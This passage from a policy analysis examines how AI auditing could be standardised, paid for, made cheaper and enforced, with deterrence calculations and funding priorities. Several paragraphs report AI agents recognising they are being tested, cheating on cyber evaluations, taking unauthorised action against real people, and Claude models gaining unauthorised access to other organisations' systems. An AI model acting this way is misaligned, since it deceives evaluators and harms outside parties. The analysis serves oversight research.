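The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. Several groups are now trying to write equivalent standards for AI.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is the most prominent organization in this area. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

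Its main proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is a scale of four assurance levels that tells readers how far to trust an audit:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI. One of the first examples is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more confidential information and covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
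- **Levels 3 and 4** would rely even less on what the company says. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

The scale would help a legislator write a precise duty. A company and its auditor would learn much more from "an audit at level 2" than from "an independent audit", and the price would be easier to estimate.

Brundage and colleagues also want a program to accredit auditors and a body to inspect them. The body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. They think existing organisations could soon provide the lower levels to all frontier developers but could not meet demand for the higher ones.

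Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell audits, so they have an interest in more auditing. But their proposal would also hold those organisations to stricter independence rules, which makes it more credible than one that only called for more audits.

Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. If the standards are ready before 2028, the Illinois auditors will be able to follow them.

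### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Illinois bans the most obvious conflicts but lets the developer choose its auditor each year. This pressure is stronger than usual in AI because evaluators also need companies' goodwill to get access to future models.

The best evidence on how to pay for audits comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from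 a central pool and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment shows that companies cut pollution when audits became more honest, even though the legal limit stayed the same. It changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the payment alone.

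Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, a pool run by the regulator and a levy on the industry as alternatives for AI, and recommend more research before anyone chooses one. A levy could be small, since 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, at its current rate of $68 billion a year, would be $6.8 million, more than three times the assumed auditor's fee in the SB 315 example. A state that collected the money could assign the auditors itself.

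### What happened in New York City

New York City began enforcing its AI audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023, so the law now has a track record. An employer that uses software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for later violations, and each day counts as a separate violation.

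For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only software that replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that definition, so an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

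The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city department in charge relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about the law never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

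Much of this checking meant reading what companies had posted online, which costs very little. Cheaper bias audits would not have fixed the problems with enforcement. The department missed violations because it seldom looked and did not look closely, and the drafters had let employers decide whether the law applied to them.

SB 315 avoids the second mistake because its computing and revenue thresholds make it harder for companies to exempt themselves. It could still repeat the first if nobody in the state government reads the auditors' reports carefully.

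### Ways to make checking cheaper

Engineers can cut the cost of testing by using fewer tasks or stopping tests early. Ndzomga found that keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved shortened benchmarks by 44–70% while ranking agents in nearly the same order. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting from the first steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, and stopping there. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing only where the result is uncertain.

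Shared software saves more because it spreads the cost of development across many users. Kapoor and Stroebl's shared testing system cut evaluation time from weeks to hours and removed frequent errors. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its own tests. In 2026 it added Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a long run. Transect may be more valuable to a regulator than Inspect because it saves expert time.

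Auditors' access can also get cheaper. In structured access, a company lets approved outsiders examine a model or its records under fixed conditions, for example by reading secret documents on the company's premises. If every company used the same contract and secure system, auditors would not have to negotiate terms each time.

Some useful checks need no special access. A regulator could buy ordinary accounts and send a developer's model 10,000 dangerous requests to see whether its filter is on. At one cent per request, the rate in the earlier filter example, this would cost $100. The stampr-AI project already monitors the models that companies offer for changes, so auditors can see when last year's findings may be out of date. Such tests work only if the company does not know who is asking, and they often break its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection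 for good-faith testers, which would cost the state almost nothing.

### Where cheap checks fail

A regulator needs to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, not how it ranks against other models. Ndzomga's shortened benchmarks preserved the rankings but predicted the actual scores much less reliably, especially when agents ran on unfamiliar software. They also left out the hardest tasks, which may be the ones that reveal a dangerous ability.

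Stopping runs early can also make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into the Zero Energy network. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded most of them as failures and saved less than $200 on a typical run. AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When AISI placed an AI agent in a closed test environment in 2026, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite precautions. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with customers, or hide an ability. Disguising a test takes skilled work, and tests that anyone can download are the easiest to recognise.

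Agents also sometimes cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so an automatic score may be wrong unless someone has checked what the agent did. Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute later tightened the security of its test systems. A test of a dangerous ability may be cheap because the tester has not paid for containment.

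### A regulator with a fixed budget

These costs affect deterrence. Suppose a regulator has $4 million a year and spends half of it building and replacing tests. It spends the other $2 million checking a random sample of the 50 models that a law covers. A developer that switches off a required safeguard saves $5 million a year.

As before, a fine *F* deters a company when *p* × *F* is larger than its saving *S*. The chance of getting caught, *p*, is the share of models that the regulator checks multiplied by the chance that a check reveals the violation.

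| Illustration | Thorough check at $400,000 | Equally thorough check at $100,000 | Shallow check at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models checked each year | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of models checked | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that a check finds the violation | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of getting caught | 8% | 32% | 12% |
| Fine needed to deter | $62.5 million | $15.6 million | $41.7 million |

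Cutting the price of a thorough check to a quarter reduces the necessary fine by three-quarters. A shallow check at the same reduced price loses most of that benefit. If it found fewer than 20% of violations, the regulator would do better to keep buying five thorough checks at the original price.

The table assumes that the regulator punishes every violation it finds. If it punished only half of them, every fine in the last row would have to double. Making the tests cheaper to run would also, on its own, help less than the table suggests, because building them would still cost $2 million and experts' pay makes up much of the cost of each check.

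Whether cheaper checks make a rule effective depends on the size of the legal fine. Under the EU's act, a company with $1 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $30 million. That is enough to deter the company if the regulator can afford 20 thorough checks, but not if it can afford only five or buys 20 shallow ones. In this case, cheaper checks can make the rule effective.

Illinois's largest fine, $3 million for a repeated violation, is too small in every column of the table. But Illinois requires every large developer to have an audit every year, rather than choosing companies at random, so cheaper audits cannot raise the number of companies checked. Auditors could use the savings to look more closely. If an audit found 80% of violations, the current maximum fine would deter a company only if breaking the rules saved it no more than $2.4 million. Deterring the developer in the example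 would take a fine of more than $6.25 million.

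## Choosing which costs to cut first

If a funder or laboratory wants a binding law and can pay for only one or two projects, it should favor those whose results would change what legislators pass and what regulators can enforce. These may not be the projects with the largest savings.

### Five questions to ask of each method

Score the answer to each question from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong):

1. **Objection.** Has an objection that a cheaper or better version would answer already changed a bill? Look for a duty that legislators cut, delayed or rewrote after the complaint.
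2. **Room to fall.** How far can the cost still fall, counting engineers' time and lost ability as well as computing?
3. **Risk.** How much would risk fall if every developer had to use the method?
4. **Checking.** Can a regulator tell whether a company uses the method and whether it works?
5. **Gap.** How much would companies leave undone without a law?

The funder should then multiply the scores rather than add them. If the scores were added, a method that no regulator can check could make up for that flaw with high scores elsewhere, even though the law would go unenforced. The product runs from 1 to 243, and raising a single score from 2 to 3 increases it by half, so the funder should ignore small differences between products.

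The scores below are judgments based on the evidence about bills, costs and enforcement.

| Question | Screening classifiers | Safeguards that survive in open-weight models | Automated evaluations | Incident detection and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | 1: opponents fought over other things | 2: would answer part of the dispute over liability and release | 3: legislators dropped audits in California and delayed them in Illinois | 2: California allowed 15 days instead of 72 hours |
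| Room to fall | 2: running costs are near zero, but building costs are not | 2: filtering data is cheap, but other methods are expensive | 3: most of the cost is people's time | 2: searching records can get cheaper, but legal judgment cannot |
| Risk | 2: does nothing for private copies | 3: protects every copy | 2: finds dangers, which a law could then act on | 2: limits repeated harm |
| Checking | 3: send test requests | 2: download the model and retrain it | 2: repeat the tests, though models may recognize them | 1: the company holds the records |
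| Gap | 1: the leaders already run them | 3: the protection earns the developer little | 2: the leaders do some voluntarily | 2: companies look but miss things |
| Product | 12 | 72 | 72 | 16 |

**Automated evaluations** score well because opponents keep complaining about missing test standards, and because AI agents may do some of the expensive skilled work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an AI safety research problem. They took 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. At $400,000 per person-year, their week cost about $15,400, so the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for a similar price.

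However, the agents had a score to improve, which someone designing a test for a new danger lacks. Anthropic has also had Claude train other models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception. A company could do the same to pass a legally required test, so a funder should pay for tests that stay secret as well as cheaper ones.

**Safeguards for open-weight models** get the same score only if they work in the largest models, which remains uncertain. If a funder thinks there is an even chance that they will, the expected score falls to 36, and automated evaluations rank first. The safeguards may still be worth funding because none of the other three methods protects a copy that someone runs privately.

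Incident detection does worst on the question about checking. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. A 72-hour reporting deadline does little good if the company takes seven months to notice what happened, so money should go to better detection before easier reporting forms.

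Regulators also can't tell a company that had no incidents from one that didn't look for them. A law that let outside evaluators read the company's records would raise the checking score from 1 to 3 and the product from 16 to 48. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His five principles for federal legislation include evaluators who work inside the company, along with required risk assessments, testing and auditing.

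**Screening classifiers** come last because they are already cheap to run and companies have reasons to adopt them without a law. Amodei, like Karnofsky, expects competition between companies to spread published safety methods. Adoption can still be incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without those filters. If that raises the gap score to 2, the product is 24, still far below the top scores.

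If two projects have similar scores, the funder should choose the one that will finish sooner, because a project that needs three years to cut a cost may finish with a method for models that nobody uses any more. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

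### Ranking the same methods without a law

A funder who wants to reduce risk directly can ignore objections and checking. The question about risk also changes, because a test that finds a danger protects people only if the developer chooses to act on the result. A method that companies would readily adopt is now the better investment, so the uptake score in this table is 4 minus the gap score.

| Method | Room to fall | Risk cut without a law | Uptake | Product |
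|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening classifiers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Incident detection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Automated evaluations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

For this aim, classifiers move from last to first in the order of costs to cut. The best project is a free, maintained filter that any company can install. It could reach even developers in countries that will never pass an AI safety law.

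A laboratory that publishes its own models should score uptake differently, because it decides whether to use the safeguard. If it scores uptake as 3, safeguards for open-weight models score 18 and rank first.

### Is political will scarcer than research?

All of this assumes that making methods cheaper is a good use of money. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, argued in 2026 that it is not the main need. He thinks companies and governments already know of many cheap measures and do not use them, so what is lacking is political will, by which he means that too few policymakers understand the danger well enough to act. He says at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums lack even a basic grasp of it.

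Segerie's evidence includes ratings by SaferAI, a group that scores how well AI companies manage risk. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The 24-point difference supports his argument, because each of the practices behind it is already in use at some company. The other 41 points are harder to interpret. No company has adopted the practices needed to earn them, perhaps because nobody will pay for them or nobody has yet made them practical. The overall scores also don't show what each missing practice would cost.

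Segerie also points to the lack of a DNA screening mandate and to an estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher. But the researchers in this estimate study policy, so it supports moving money to advocacy from policy papers more than from engineers.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thinks that about forty measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the danger of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. He apparently means systems near human ability, not far beyond it. He has sharply lowered his estimate of how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to adopt.

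#### Low appetite as a reason to cut costs

Shlegeris's pessimism can support either side. Suppose that a company will accept a total safety cost of *W*, and that each measure costs *c*. The number of measures it adopts is

*n* = *W* / *c*

A company with a *W* of 10 adopts ten of the forty measures if each costs 1. Halving the cost of each measure or doubling *W* would raise the number to twenty, so a funder should compare how much each change would cost. Shlegeris thinks safety researchers spend too much effort on techniques that only a very willing company would use. One reason he gives is that employees don't want to make their companies look reckless, so they seldom say how little delay the companies would tolerate.

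The formula also implies that if *W* is zero, cutting *c* achieves nothing unless the measure pays for itself. DNA screening seems to face a similar problem in Congress.

Companies' appetite for a safety method also depends on which resources it uses. Shlegeris mentions their time, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pacing inside a company as a series of decisions to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. A method that saves computing but still takes a scarce team three months to install does little to reduce that conflict, so a ready-made tool would help more.

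Segerie agrees with part of this. He considers engineering that makes safety methods cheap for companies to adopt to be among the most useful research. He notes that more than a year after Anthropic published its classifiers, nobody had released a ready-to-use library of such methods, so each company's safety team builds its own. He thinks a shared library would help smaller companies most, because their safety teams may have only a few people.

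#### Something concrete to require

A working method also gives legislators something to put in a bill, as Karnofsky hoped companies' safety policies would. An advocate who persuades a minister that AI is dangerous still has to propose what the law should require.

Segerie replies that advocates already have enough to ask for. The EU's code of practice needs enforcement, and incident reporting would produce data to show whether current safeguards are failing. He also doubts that a dramatic event will create political will unless officials already understand the danger. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the ministerial staff he met took cyberattacks more seriously but went no further. But in Illinois, the House sponsor of SB 315 cited Mythos in support of the bill, so the announcement may have helped more where a bill was already pending.

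Segerie adds that AI will automate much of the research but not the slow work of persuading people, so persuasion will become the scarcer skill. The experiment with nine agents is consistent with his claim about research. His claim about persuasion is plausible, but it is hard to prove what advocacy achieves. Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament and helped bring about hearings on superintelligence. That is a lot for one person to achieve, though hearings fall short of a law. Segerie also acknowledges an interest, since his think tank does the kind of work he wants funders to support.

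Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts that risk at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is and 19% under a strong, enforced international agreement. He raised the second figure from 7%, partly because the benefit depends on how well governments and companies carry out the agreement. He thinks near-ideal execution would cut the remaining risk by about half. These are one person's judgments, but they suggest that political will would reduce the risk more than better methods alone, and that much of the remaining risk would depend on methods.

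A funder can settle the question for a particular bill by looking at why it is stuck:

- If the bill has no sponsor, or its sponsors cannot explain the danger, pay for advocacy.
- If legislators want to act but opponents say that nobody can perform the duty, pay for engineering.
- If the opponents object to liability or to state regulation, neither kind of research grant will do much, and the money may be better spent on lawyers who can redraft the bill.

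### Who pays for safety research

AI companies are probably the largest funders of work that makes safety methods cheaper, because they save money when it succeeds. Anthropic has published a partial figure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research computing in the week of July 13–20, 2026, and AI-led research and development used about 12%.

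Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to a company filing that Gan cites. If half of that went to research, 6% of that half would be roughly $167 million in three months. Much of that money would go to making models safer in the first place, not to making safety cheaper.

Philanthropic funding is much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributed about $34 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has directed more than $300 million to AI safety over its lifetime. Governments also fund safety work, for instance through the UK institute. None of these totals separates work on lowering costs from other safety work.

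Given this imbalance, a philanthropic funder should avoid projects that companies already have a reason to pay for, such as cutting the running cost of filters. It can do more by funding tests that companies do not control. METR, for example, is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Chan and Huamani report that companies give it access and computing credits. Donations to METR mainly pay for staff.

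### How companies could divide their computing power

Safety research is costly partly because it uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or train a better model. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible the following year. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring and independent audits but sets no amount of computing for safety.

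Gan models how a regulator should divide a company's computing among capability research (a share *x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*). The full-speed shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, which Gan assumed rather than measured. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. Its 75% chance of losing control of AI in that period comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

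Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, and the danger at each moment shrinks by the factor e^(−*S*). Knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ √(*s* / 0.05)]

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns. Over 18 months at 5%, safety knowledge (*S*) reaches about 1.55, which cuts the danger at the end to about a fifth of what it would be without that knowledge.

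Gan then lets the regulator take 11.5% of the value that customers would have received during those 18 months, or about two months' worth. A company that gives safety the same share of computing throughout can then raise that share to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving safety more computing at the start lowers it to 51%. In that plan, safety gets more than a third of all computing at first and drops back to 5% by the middle of the climb in ability. This works better because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and early computing is worth less to customers because the models are weaker. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

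Taking computing from customers for extra safety work costs less than slowing capability research if all the chips that research no longer needs can be used to serve customers with the finished model. Slowing capability research costs less if those chips would sit idle, or if research already takes more than about 64% of computing. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan concludes from these accounts that the computing for extra safety work should come from capability research.

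The model also gives a reason to value safeguards that need little computing, besides helping to pass laws. If the 45% of computing used for customers includes a filter with an inference overhead of 24%, cutting the overhead to 1% would free about 8% of the company's total computing without taking anything from customers. Moving that computing to safety research would raise the research share from 5% to about 13%, close to Gan's 14.8%. But companies in the model by Jensen and colleagues used part of such savings to improve performance, and nothing in current law would stop real companies from doing the same.

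A regulator could not yet enforce a rule that a fixed share of computing go to safety. Anthropic's 6% figure relies on employees' best-effort labels for a single week, and the company plans its computing as one pool. It does intend to let outside evaluators check such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Funding a standard way to label computing would be a cheap early step towards such a rule.

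### Signs that a program is failing

Before spending anything, a funder should write down which objection the project is meant to remove, which bill or regulator might use the result, and when to check its progress.

After the cost of a safety method falls, a funder can compare opponents' letters from before and after, in the same way as for an amended bill. If the objections have not changed, the funder should stop paying for lower costs and work on the objections in the new letters. Classifiers would have failed this test in 2026, when opponents of SB 315 were arguing about auditors.

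If companies use the method but no bill mentions it, the project may still be a success for a funder who wants to reduce risk directly, but it is not helping to pass laws. The search for mentions should include regulators' guidance and companies' published safety frameworks, since SB 315 makes a company's own promises enforceable. Some rules cannot be checked because they are confidential. For example, the federal government reviews frontier models under a framework that supports an executive order of June 2, 2026, but outsiders cannot see which methods the framework calls for. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it.

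A bill that names a safety method because the method is weak is most dangerous when it also blocks stricter rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, assessed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. He found it stronger than an earlier federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have pre-empted so much state law.

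The funder can detect this by running the required test on the main models already on sale. If they all pass and the bill also bars states from requiring more, the funder should oppose the bill, even though it cites the funder's work.
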